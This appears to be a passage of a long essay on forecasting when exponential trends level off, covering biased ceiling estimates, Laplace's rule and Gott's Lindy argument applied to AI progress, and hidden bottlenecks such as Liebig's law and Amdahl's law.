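Ceilings estimated from early data tend to be too low, so the problem is bias as well as uncertainty. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examines the Bass model, which marketers use to forecast the spread of new products. The model assumes that some people buy on their own initiative and others imitate earlier buyers. Researchers had noticed that its estimated ceiling, the total number of people who will ever buy the product, was often close to the number who had already bought it. For twelve innovations, whenever the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%.

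The same thing happened in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, so the problem need not come from a model that doesn't suit the products. Under realistic conditions, the fits could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate the strength of imitation by 30%. The two errors go together because faster initial growth can hide the effect of a nearby ceiling. For six innovations, making the model more flexible made the estimates drift more.

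Another reason is that failed fits may go unreported. In the earlier example of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, if the first two measurements are perfect and the third has a typical error of 5%, the third will be too high for any logistic curve to fit about 43% of the time. An analyst may then conclude that the method has failed and report nothing. In the other 57% of cases the fit succeeds, but the median estimate of the ceiling is only about 230. If people collect only the successful fits, most of the ceilings they see will be much too low.

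Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates of a ceiling tend towards about twice the current level. A logistic curve reaches its turning point, where growth is fastest, at half its ceiling, so these estimates place the turning point at about the present. The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated contagion, fitting a new logistic curve as each batch of cases arrived. The estimated turning point stayed close to the date of the forecast and moved along with it until the real turning point came, at about the twentieth time step. Decades of peak oil predictions show the same pattern.

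In July 2020, Wang and colleagues forecast that COVID-19 would peak in late October and infect 14.12 million people worldwide in total. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the real number was at least ten times as high by September 2021.

They suggest treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound. They also mention the forecaster Theodore Modis's remedy of fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling. Both are sensible corrections for the usual error, but neither works for every shape of H. If growth slows markedly at the start and then hardly at all, a logistic fit will project further slowing, and its ceiling will be too low. If damping is sudden, its ceiling will be too high. For example, the quantity in the table with a ceiling of 128 doubled exactly until it reached 64, and a logistic curve fitted to those points would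 have no ceiling.

### Spain in March 2020

A slowdown that has already begun is better evidence than a steady trend, but it may not reveal whether growth will stop. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied this problem during Spain's first wave of COVID-19. In their model, uninfected people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p, either because they have essential jobs or because they break the rules. Infected people pass on the virus at a rate β and recover or die at a rate m. Provided that most of the population is still uninfected, the growth rate of active cases eventually settles at

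β × p/(q + p) − m

The epidemic shrinks if this is negative and keeps growing exponentially if it is positive. In both cases confinement bends the curve.

One set of values estimated from the Spanish data was β = 0.425, p = 0.007, q = 0.062 and m = 0.021 per day. With these values, active cases would double every 1.7 days before confinement. After confinement began, the formula gives growth of 2.2% a day, or a doubling about every 31 days. This would look like a dramatic slowdown on a chart, but the epidemic would keep growing until it began to run out of people to infect. If people had left confinement at a little under half the estimated rate, the epidemic would have shrunk.

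Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spain's daily figures up to 29 March, and it matched them well. Of the parameter values compatible with the data, 26% led to a peak and 74% to continued growth at a slower rate. Active cases in fact peaked around 18 April. This is consistent with the forecast, because outcomes with a 26% chance happen about one time in four, and Spain tightened its lockdown on 30 March, after the data ended. Anyone who had used the same data to claim that a peak was certain would have been right partly by luck.

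Much remained uncertain even after the peak. With data up to 9 May, the date on which active cases would fall below 1,000 was uncertain by about three months, centred on the end of October. Reported cases began to depart from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

The uncertainty did not come mainly from bad data. Castro and colleagues used their own model to generate noise-free figures for an epidemic that confinement slowed but did not control. Fitted only to the growing phase, the model still produced a wide range of possible futures and gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control. Adding data did not always narrow the range. They also point out that logistic and similar curves cannot represent growth that slows without stopping. Fitting one therefore rules out in advance the outcome that three quarters of the Spanish parameter values implied.

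Early data can be more useful for short forecasts. *Predictive Accuracy of a Hierarchical Logistic Model of Cumulative SARS-CoV-2 Case Growth* tested predictions made at the end of March 2020 for 251 countries and regions. Accuracy was very high almost everywhere after two weeks, high in most regions after a month, and still notable in the majority after two months. A hierarchical model estimates many regions together, so data from places where the outbreak was further along may have improved predictions for the others. A curve with the wrong ceiling can also be quite accurate for two weeks, because the ceiling may have little effect over so short a period.

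### Goodman's emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction applies to every inference from past to future, including inferring an unknown ceiling from early growth. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, every emerald examined before a certain time t was green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue, so the same observations fit the prediction that the next emerald after t will be green and the prediction that it will be grue, which means blue. Goodman answered that people should prefer "green" because they have long used it in predictions, while "grue" has no such history. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that philosophers had long known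 that a past pattern can continue in many ways, and disputes Goodman's further argument that no account of induction can choose between them. Goodman's answer is little help with growth, because although "exponential until half the ceiling, then levelling off" has the same structure as "grue", sigmoids are common and people have used them in forecasts for generations.

### What does help

Knowing the ceiling independently of the growth data greatly narrows the forecast. Suppose 2% of households own some new appliance and ownership is doubling every year. Ownership can't exceed 100%, so there is room for fewer than six more doublings. If every household will eventually buy one, the turning point is about 5.6 years away on a logistic curve and about 4.6 years away with sudden damping. The two forecasts differ by about a year, whereas the difference could be unlimited if the ceiling were unknown.

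The ceiling must be known, though. A hundred per cent of households is only an upper limit on it, and if just a tenth ever want the appliance, the turning point could be less than two years off. Sandberg and colleagues discuss a proposed rule that logistic predictions become reliable once the quantity passes a third of its ceiling. Applying the rule requires already knowing the ceiling, and the work that proposed it had badly underestimated the ceilings.

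Knowing the mechanism behind growth can make it possible to estimate a limit even when there is no obvious natural maximum. In a simple epidemic where people mix at random, infections begin to decline once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is between 2 and 4, that fraction is between 50% and 75%. A rough early estimate of R₀ therefore gives a fairly narrow range for the threshold, if the mechanism is right. But in real epidemics people don't mix at random, and lockdowns change the number of people each case infects.

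The mechanism may limit when growth stops but not the level it reaches. In Brazil's Zika outbreak of 2015 and 2016, simple models could not forecast the turning point from case counts alone. But the disease depended on mosquitoes, which become scarce from May each year. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* argues from this that the turning point would probably come before May 2016. With the turning point fixed at the start of February, March or April, the estimates of the outbreak's final size converged as data accumulated.

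Waiting for more data also makes the ceiling easier to estimate, but it delays the forecast. Before the turning point, a logistic fit is sensitive to the growth rate and almost insensitive to the ceiling, and afterwards this reverses. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* analyses the second phase of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which reached its turning point on 24 May. A fit to the data up to 25 May estimated a maximum of 223 cases. The estimate was 271 four days later, but it had settled at about 250 by 2 June and barely moved after that. The analysis could identify the outbreak's turning points only five to ten days after they had happened.

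Toronto also shows that growth can resume after a curve levels off. The first wave passed its turning point in March, and a sigmoid fitted to it in early April would have described that wave well, but by late April cases were rising again. Data from after the turning point can reveal the ceiling of the current process, but they can't rule out a second process that hasn't begun.

### Reading the curve from either side

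Anyone who concludes from a straight line on a logarithmic chart that no ceiling is near is assuming that growth slows gradually as it approaches a ceiling. The straight line isn't strong evidence unless that assumption has its own support, such as data on how similar processes have slowed.

A sceptic who fits a sigmoid to the same chart and finds a turning point close to the present is in no better position. In the contagion simulation, the fitted turning point was close to the present whether the real one was near or far off, so this result has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The same applies to sigmoids fitted to data on oil, epidemics and the length of tasks AI models can complete. A sceptic with independent grounds to expect a limit should present those grounds, since the fitted curve adds almost nothing to them.

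The faster a quantity doubles, the less an unknown ceiling matters for predicting when growth will stop. If estimates of the ceiling differ by a factor of ten, they differ by about 3.3 doublings. If the quantity doubles every twenty years, that is about 66 years, and a forecaster may reasonably decline to give a date. If it doubles every four months, that is about thirteen months.

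## How long to expect a trend of unknown cause to last

If early data don't reveal a trend's ceiling and nobody understands what drives the trend, its age may be the only evidence of how long it will last. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and, much later, the astrophysicist Richard Gott used different reasoning to reach nearly the same forecast, that a trend has about an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. This forecast depends on what one assumes about the hazard, which is the chance that a trend ends in the next period given that it has lasted until now.

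### Laplace's rule

In the early nineteenth century Laplace asked how likely the sun was to rise tomorrow, given only that it had risen every day so far. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) explains that he compared the problem to drawing balls from an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, putting each ball back before drawing the next, when the first n balls drawn are all white. For a trend, a white ball represents a period in which growth stays on trend, and a black ball represents a period in which the trend breaks.

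Let p be the chance that any one period stays on trend. Laplace assumed that p never changes and that, before any draws, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The chance of n unbroken periods is then p^n, which averages 1/(n+1) over all values of p. The chance of n + m unbroken periods averages 1/(n+m+1). Dividing this by 1/(n+1) gives the chance of m more unbroken periods after n of them:

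chance of m more = (n+1)/(n+m+1)

After ten unbroken periods, the chance that the next one is also unbroken is 11/12, or 92%. The chance of ten more is 11/21, or 52%. After a hundred unbroken periods, the chance of a hundred more is 50.2%.

The chance of ten more periods is higher than the 42% found by applying the hazard of 1/12 ten times. The hazard is uncertain and may be much lower than 1/12, and each further unbroken period makes the lower values more probable.

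If the sun has risen every day for 5,000 years, Laplace's rule of succession gives odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that it will rise tomorrow. Critics ridiculed this figure, but Laplace meant the rule for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises. He had added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

### Gott at the Berlin Wall

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had come at no particular moment in its history, so he reckoned there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it fell at the start of that middle half, the Wall would last another three times its current age, and if it fell at the end, another third of its current age. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years (Gott 1997, *A grim reckoning*).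 It came down 20 years after his visit, within that range.

The general formula is

chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past = 1/(1+Y)

For a thing's remaining life to be at least Y times its current age, the visitor must have arrived in the first 1/(1+Y) of its total life. A visit at a random moment has a 1/(1+Y) chance of doing so. Laplace's formula for the chance that a trend that has held for n periods will hold for m more gives almost the same answer when n is large and m = Y × n.

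Gott published the argument in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993) and used it to estimate with 95% confidence that the human species will last between 0.2 and 8 million years in total. Ord traces the name "Lindy" to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who in 1982 named a similar regularity after a delicatessen where comedians discussed how long careers in comedy would last.

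The formula has a good record in Gott's own tests. On the day his paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running in New York. Ord reports that 42 had closed by 2016, all within the 95% limits, and that the limits held for 94% of the 313 national leaders in power that day. But the limits run from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age, so the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objects that anyone could succeed with intervals this wide. He thinks critics should look instead at the high probabilities the formula gives to very long lives. It gave the musical *Cats*, which had run for 6,263 days by November 1999, a one in five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years, but the show had closed by 2007.

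### Seven years of AI progress

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the essayist Scott Alexander lists forecasters who called the end of other trends too early, then recommends understanding the process that generates a trend wherever possible. For people who don't trust anyone's model of AI progress, he proposes the Lindy rule as the default. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and concludes that it should last about another seven. He puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

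Gott's formula gives the same figure. Two years is 2/7 of the trend's age, so the chance that it lasts two more years is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/7), or 7/9, and the chance that it ends within that time is 2/9. Counting from 2017, another date Alexander mentions, would make the trend nine years old and lower the chance of it ending to 18%.

Alexander describes the seven years both as what to expect "on average" and as a median, but under the distribution that gives 22%, it is only the median. The trend has a one in two chance of lasting more than seven further years, one in ten of lasting more than 63, and one in a hundred of lasting more than 693. These small chances add about 16 years to the mean for each tenfold extension of the horizon, so the mean is infinite. *An Attempted Derivation of the Lindy Effect* also derives an infinite mean and a finite median from Laplace's rule.

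Ord shows that the mean and the median cannot both equal the present age, so anyone who uses the rule has to choose. He also discusses a suggestion by the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a thing's health drifts up and down at random and its life ends when its health falls below a minimum. In the long run, that makes the median remaining life three times the present age. For a trend that is seven years old, the choice matters a good deal:

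| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years | Median remaining life | Mean remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean remaining life equals age | 40% | 2.9 years | 7 years |
| Median remaining life equals age | 22% | 7 years | Infinite |
| Health drifts at random | 12% | 21 years | Infinite |

A simple way to arrive at the 40% is to suppose that the trend needs two separate things to continue, such as funding and new ideas, and that each has its own unknown hazard. Gott's formula gives each a 7/9 chance of lasting two years, so the chance that both do is 49/81, or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the trend ends by then. The chance that both last another seven years is a quarter. Because the forecast depends on whether the trend faces one threat or several, even someone who claims to know nothing about the trend must decide which to assume.

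Alexander also applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, and growth can change shape by speeding up. The 22% chance that the present pattern ends therefore covers both a slowdown and a speedup in AI progress, and the rule can't be used to work out how likely each one is.

### When survival lowers the hazard, and when it raises it

Whether survival makes a trend safer depends on what we already know about the hazard, though people who cite a long record often assume that it does. Suppose three trends have each doubled ten times without a break.

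If a trend has a constant but unknown chance of ending at each doubling, as in Laplace's urn, the estimated chance that it ends at the next doubling falls from 1/2 before any doublings to 1/12 after ten.

For another trend, the hazard is known to be exactly 5% per doubling. Ten doublings without a slowdown give no reason to revise that figure, just as ten heads in a row give no reason to revise the odds for a coin known to be fair.

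The last trend will break during one of its first twenty doublings, with each equally likely at the outset. Its hazard, the chance that it breaks during the next doubling if it hasn't broken already, starts at 1 in 20. After ten doublings without a break, only ten possibilities remain, so the hazard has risen to 1 in 10.

| Clean doublings so far | Constant but unknown hazard | Known hazard of 5% | Known outer limit of 20 |
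|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 14% | 5% | 7% |
| 10 | 8% | 5% | 10% |
| 15 | 6% | 5% | 20% |
| 19 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

After ten doublings, the three hazards are similar but the forecasts differ. The chance of five more clean doublings is 69% with the unknown hazard, 77% with the known one and 50% with the outer limit. We can't tell the three cases apart from the growth record, because all of them have produced the same ten doublings.

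When a trend's hazard is unknown, its survival is evidence that the hazard is low, but does not make the trend any sturdier. Ord's example is a radioactive isotope with an unknown half-life. The longer one of its atoms survives, the more evidence there is that the isotope decays slowly, even though the atom is as likely to decay as it ever was. Likewise, in a mixed population where every member's hazard stays constant, the survivors are sturdier on average than the original population because the fragile members fail early.

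This effect can persist even if each trend becomes more likely to end as it ages. Ord considers hazards that grow as a power of age, with an unknown multiplier. If the hazard is proportional to age, an old trend still has a longer expected future than a young one, but its chance of lasting as long again is about a quarter instead of a half. If the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people late in life, the effect disappears.

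The Lindy rule also assumes that the hazard could be very close to zero. Suppose instead that outside events, such as a war or a change in the law, give the trend at least a 5% chance of ending in each period, and that every hazard from 5% to 100% is equally likely at the start. After a hundred unbroken periods, the chance of a hundred more is 0.95^100 × 101/201, or 0.3%. Without the minimum, Laplace's rule gives 50%. Ignoring a minimum hazard can therefore make a long-range forecast badly wrong, even when it hardly affects the forecast for the next period.

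### What ten clean doublings can rule out

Laplace's rule requires a prior for the hazard. A statistician who would rather avoid choosing one can ask instead which hazards are compatible with the record. If the hazard per period is h, the chance of n periods without a break is (1−h)^n. The largest hazard that the record allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1−h)^n = 0.05

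For large n the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". A surgeon who has performed an operation 300 times without a death can be 95% confident that the risk of death is below about 1%.

After ten doublings without a slowdown, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the hazard at 30% per doubling, and the exact limit is 26%. At a hazard of 26%, ten doublings in a row without a slowdown have a 5% chance, whether they are the ten already observed or the next ten. So the record is compatible with everything from a trend that will almost certainly double ten more times without slowing to one that almost certainly won't. Laplace's prior gives nearly the same limit, with a 5% probability that the hazard is above 24%.

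More doublings would narrow this range, but exponential growth cannot continue for many doublings. To be 95% confident that the hazard is below 1% per doubling, one would need to see about 300 doublings without a slowdown. By then, a quantity that began at one would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who is confident that a growth trend has a very low hazard per doubling must therefore have a reason besides the trend's record.

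### Years or doublings

Laplace's rule counts periods, so its forecast depends on how long a period is. For a trend that is seven years old, the chance of another seven years is 67% if one counts a single seven-year period, 53% if one counts years and 50.3% if one counts months. *Survival Times and Probabilities* argues that the forecast should not depend on the choice between months and years, since people chose those units for convenience. It proposes a hazard rate that acts continuously, so that time does not have to be divided into periods.

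The forecast still depends on whether we measure the trend's age in years or in doublings, and this choice can matter much more. Suppose a quantity has doubled twelve times in seven years, and the doublings have sped up so that each now takes 3.6 months. If the trend lasts as long again in years, it will continue for another seven. At the current pace, that is 23 more doublings, or growth by a factor of about ten million. If it lasts as long again in doublings, it will go through twelve more, which would take 3.6 years and multiply the quantity by about 4,000. The chance that the trend ends within two years is 22% if we count years and 36% if we count doublings.

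The population forecast of 1960 shows how far apart two clocks can be. Von Foerster and his colleagues had data for almost two thousand years. Gott's formula, applied to those years, would have given the pattern about a 0.15% chance of ending within the next three, and the growth rate peaked in 1963. But population had doubled only three or four times in that period, and by 1960 it was growing so fast that three years made up about a tenth of a doubling. Counting in doublings would have raised the chance to between 2% and 3%. That is still low, but it is more than ten times as high. (As a famous failure, it isn't a fair test of either clock.)

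A forecaster should measure a trend's age in years or in doublings depending on what might end it. Political or financial threats probably arise at some rate per year, however fast the quantity is growing, so years suit them better. If an input might run out, doublings are the better unit, because a single doubling may use as much of the input as all earlier growth combined. When a trend is speeding up, such a shortage arrives sooner than the trend's age in years would suggest. But the forecaster already needs some idea of the trend's cause to choose between the two units this way.

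### Caves's dogs

Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, has been Gott's most persistent critic. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to members of his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's formula gave each dog an even chance of doing so. Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour, so Gott should have expected to make $3,000, but he declined. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reports that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet, an outcome with a 1 in 64 chance under Gott's formula.

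Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, replies that the formula applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He expected the 95% limits to hold for at least 22 of the 24. Caves thinks Gott concedes the argument with this reply. About half the dogs in a large group are in the first half of their lives, which is clear without the formula, but it doesn't follow that a particular thirteen-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 26. Once one knows a dog's age, the right method is to start from one's prior beliefs about dogs' lifespans, remove the lifespans shorter than that age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. The randomness of the visit then doesn't affect the forecast.

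Ord points out that estimates can be too high exactly as often as they are too low and still be of little use. If someone estimates every year of a person's life that their remaining life will equal their current age, half the estimates will be too high and half too low, whatever the distribution of lifespans. But the estimates will usually be very wrong, because almost all infants have many more years left than they have lived, and almost all pensioners have far fewer.

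Caves seems right that the random visit does not by itself justify the forecast. Gott and Caves also disagree over how to express complete ignorance of a lifespan. Gott starts with a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude, then gives less weight to long lifespans because they make it less likely that a visitor would arrive so early. Caves replies that long-lived things are also more likely to be in progress when a visitor arrives, and that the two effects cancel. Gott agrees that they cancel when the prior comes from data on actual lifespans, but not when it expresses ignorance.

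Laplace's method avoids this dispute because it doesn't assume that we observe the trend at a random point in its life. It gives almost the same forecast by assuming that the trend has a constant chance of ending in each period, and that this chance is unknown and may be near zero. Caves accepts Gott's formula as the best bet for something with no identifiable time scale, such as a typical lifespan, cycle or deadline, but he denies that most of the things people apply it to fit that description.

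One example is *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's formula gave it a 50% chance of publishing for at least another 123 years. Caves suggests that an established journal's risk of closing may depend on the length of a human lifetime, since its managers and loyal readers come and go on that time scale. If the risk is a constant one in sixty per year, the chance of lasting another 123 years drops to 13%. If the risk falls with age but the sixty-year scale still has some influence, the chance is about 31%. Caves doesn't insist on these numbers, but uses them to show that even a rough time scale changes the forecast substantially.

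By 1996 the Chicago White Sox baseball team had gone 79 years without winning the World Series. Gott's formula gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, whereas assuming that every team was equally likely to win each year gave 26%. They won in 2005. This is only weak evidence for the assumption of equal chances, favouring it by 2.6 to 1, but improving on the formula required almost no knowledge of baseball.

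Gott does not claim that his formula predicts better than more information would. He used the example of Bill Clinton, who had been US president for 127 days when the *Nature* paper appeared. Clinton's time in office alone gave a 95% range of 3 to 4,953 more days. Adding the terms of previous presidents narrowed it to 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules and the chance of re-election narrowed it to 226 to 2,796. Clinton left office after 2,795 more days, so all three ranges were correct, but the narrowest would have been far more useful to someone planning for the next administration.

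Gott also accepts that some moments are not random. He would not use the formula at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Forecasts of trends may have the same problem. If people start discussing a trend as soon as it becomes noticeable, they catch it early and the formula will tend to underestimate how much longer it will last, though it may overestimate this if they discuss the trend because they suspect it is about to break.

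On Caves's standard, the Lindy rule is a weak basis for forecasting AI, because we already have a rough time scale. Alexander notes that forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost, and that those who study the subject closely think developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. He would presumably agree that the rule is weak here, since he offers it only to people who reject such forecasting models. He reasonably argues that a sceptic who treats AI as a complete mystery has no basis for being confident that progress will stop this year. But an enthusiast who treats it as a mystery should also accept the 22%, and an even chance that the trend ends within seven years.

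### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued that trends exist but are not laws. A law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular stretch of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that sustain it. He accused historical forecasters of treating trends as unconditional and failing to imagine that the conditions could change. His example was population growth, which might continue for hundreds or thousands of years and then change within a decade, and the growth rate of world population did peak in 1963.

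One can accept all of this and still give a trend a probability of continuing. Insurers set premiums on houses without a law of nature that houses stay standing. The hazard expresses how often the relevant conditions change, and Laplace's rule estimates it for someone who cannot name those conditions. Popper's argument also doesn't show that a trend will end soon, since conditions that can change may still last another century.

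Popper's objection is more damaging to the assumption that the hazard is constant. A trend's survival shows that the conditions it depends on have held so far. If growth itself undermines those conditions, the hazard rises, and past survival is a poor guide to the future. Popper's remedy was to find the conditions and state them explicitly, so that the trend follows from known laws and particular circumstances. In 1960 that would have meant asking how many children people wanted and whether that number was likely to stay the same. The two thousand years of population estimates contained no direct evidence on either question.

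## How a bottleneck stays hidden while growth is steady

Popper advised finding the conditions that a trend depends on, but a record of steady growth may not reveal them. A bottleneck can exist for decades, and even be common knowledge, without affecting growth until it binds.

### The scarcest input

In 1828 the German agronomist Carl Sprengel tried to explain why spreading salt on fields sometimes helped crops and sometimes did nothing. He concluded that where it did nothing, the soil either had enough salt already or lacked something else. If a plant needs twelve substances, he wrote, it will not grow when one of them is missing, and it will grow poorly when one is in short supply. Textbooks usually credit this principle, the law of the minimum, to the chemist Justus von Liebig, who published a version in 1855, but *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants*, by van der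 Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, traces it to Sprengel. Liebig illustrated the law with a barrel with staves of unequal length, which holds water only up to the top of the shortest.

For three inputs, the law is

output = min(a, b, c)

Each letter stands for the output that one input would allow if the others were unlimited. In the bakery example, demand starts at 100 loaves a day and doubles every year, and the oven can bake 1,000 a day. Suppose the bakery also has a delivery van that can carry 1,200 a day.

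| Year | Demand | Oven | Van | Loaves sold | Loaves sold with two ovens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

In year 3 the oven is only a third of a doubling from its limit, but sales are the same as they would be if it could bake a million loaves.

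The van's limit stays hidden even longer, because it still has no effect on sales in year 5, after growth has stopped. A baker who correctly blames the oven and buys another will sell only 1,200 loaves a day, although customers would buy 3,200.

Biologists can find the binding input by experiment. *Evolutionary implications of Liebig's law of the minimum* describes growing the bacterium *E. coli* in flasks with four concentrations of nitrogen and three of magnesium. Nitrogen was the limiting nutrient where adding more of it raised the density of bacteria, and magnesium was limiting where it made no difference. A growth record usually contains no such comparison, because nobody varied one input while holding the others constant. Even the experiment finds only the input that binds now. Giving the baker a second oven in year 2 would have changed nothing and revealed nothing about the van.

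The law is an idealisation. *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum* notes that critics say the law models crop growth poorly, and that one comparison across eleven sets of growth data favoured a model in which the effects of nutrients add up. If a plentiful input can partly make up for a scarce one, growth will begin to slow before the scarce one runs out, which gives some warning.

### A step too small to notice

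A step can also stay hidden because it takes very little of the total time. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, considered a proposal to speed up computing by joining many processors. He reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were for housekeeping, such as moving data around, and that this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought programmers might halve it but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, and the processors seemed unable to share this work. He concluded that parallel machines could be at most five to seven times as fast as a sequential one, which is roughly the limit if a fifth or a seventh of the work must still be done one step at a time.

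His paper had no equations. The formula that now bears his name, in the form that Saylor Academy gives, is

overall gain = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes on work one can accelerate, and s is how many times faster that work becomes. Suppose a job takes 20 hours and one of those hours can't be shortened, so that p is 95%.

| Speed of the other 95% | Time for the whole job | Overall gain | Slow step's share of the time |
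|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10.5 hours | 1.9 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.9 hours | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.2 hours | 16.8 | 84% |
| Infinite | 1 hour | 20 | 100% |

If s doubles every year, Amdahl's law produces exactly a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). The first example of levelling off, the sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000, is the case where 0.1% of the work is never sped up. Few people would list a step that takes a thousandth of the time as a possible bottleneck, but after ten doublings of s it takes about half the time.

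Unlike the oven, this kind of bottleneck slows growth gradually, but the slow step's share of the time is a much clearer warning sign than the growth rate. Over the first six doublings, the growth rate drops only from 100% to 89%, while that share rises sixtyfold, from 0.1% to 6%.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same job. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that the sequential part can become negligible in larger problems. Someone with a hundred processors could finish the old 20-hour calculation in 1.2 hours, but they may prefer to spend the full 20 hours on a larger one. If they spend one hour on the sequential part and 19 on parallel work a hundred times as large, they get 95 times as much done as before. This works only if the sequential part doesn't grow with the problem.

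### How far one input can replace another

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If an input's price rises 1% relative to another's, and users respond by cutting its quantity relative to the other by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. An elasticity of zero means the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, which is the law of the minimum. At an elasticity of 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of another, however severe.

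Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ (1 − share))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here "share" is the fraction of total spending that went to those tasks beforehand, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They apply the formula to software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and to all cognitive work, which they put at about a third.

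| Elasticity | Rise in output from infinite software | Rise in output from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1 − share), which is Amdahl's ceiling with shares of spending instead of shares of time. The results are probably too low for the long run, because the calculation assumes that workers replaced by machines stay idle, when many of them would move to other tasks.

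Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and describe the tasks that still need people as "weak links". They cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 to 0.7, and they treat these estimates as upper limits because firms can also respond to prices by automating new tasks. They also note that computers' share of US business income rose to 4.3% around 2000 and then fell to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. An input's share should fall if it becomes abundant but can't easily replace other inputs. The exact elasticity greatly affects forecasts, and disputes over whether a shortage of computing power would hold back automated AI research depend largely on it.

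In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the US economy, growth can speed up for 75 years even with a permanent bottleneck in place. In one future, machines eventually do everything. In another, a few per cent of tasks always need people. In a third, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises from about 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075 in all three, and Jones and Tonetti describe the paths as "indistinguishable for the next 75 years". Much later, growth explodes if machines do everything and falls towards 0.5% a year if a few per cent of tasks always need people.

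The bottleneck would show much sooner if machines throughout the economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry. Income in the full-automation scenario would then become infinite before 2060, so the paths would have to separate by then.

Other economists expect bottlenecks to matter less. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in effect replies that large gains will not come until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Both sides accept that weak links exist and that machines might remove them. They disagree mainly about how quickly that would happen, and steady growth so far doesn't show which side is right.

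### Eighteen times the research effort

A trend can also stay steady because people put more and more into it. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, asked how much research each doubling took. They began from the identity

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

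"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of semiconductor researchers by dividing the industry's research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. Doubling chip density every two years came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate had stayed about the same, research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18. At recent productivity, the research effort of the early 1970s would double chip density in about 36 years instead of two.

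A chart of transistor counts doesn't show this decline in research productivity, because research effort doubled about once a decade and offset it almost exactly. Extending the chart therefore means assuming that research effort will keep growing, and that growth is limited by things such as the industry's revenue and the supply of engineers.

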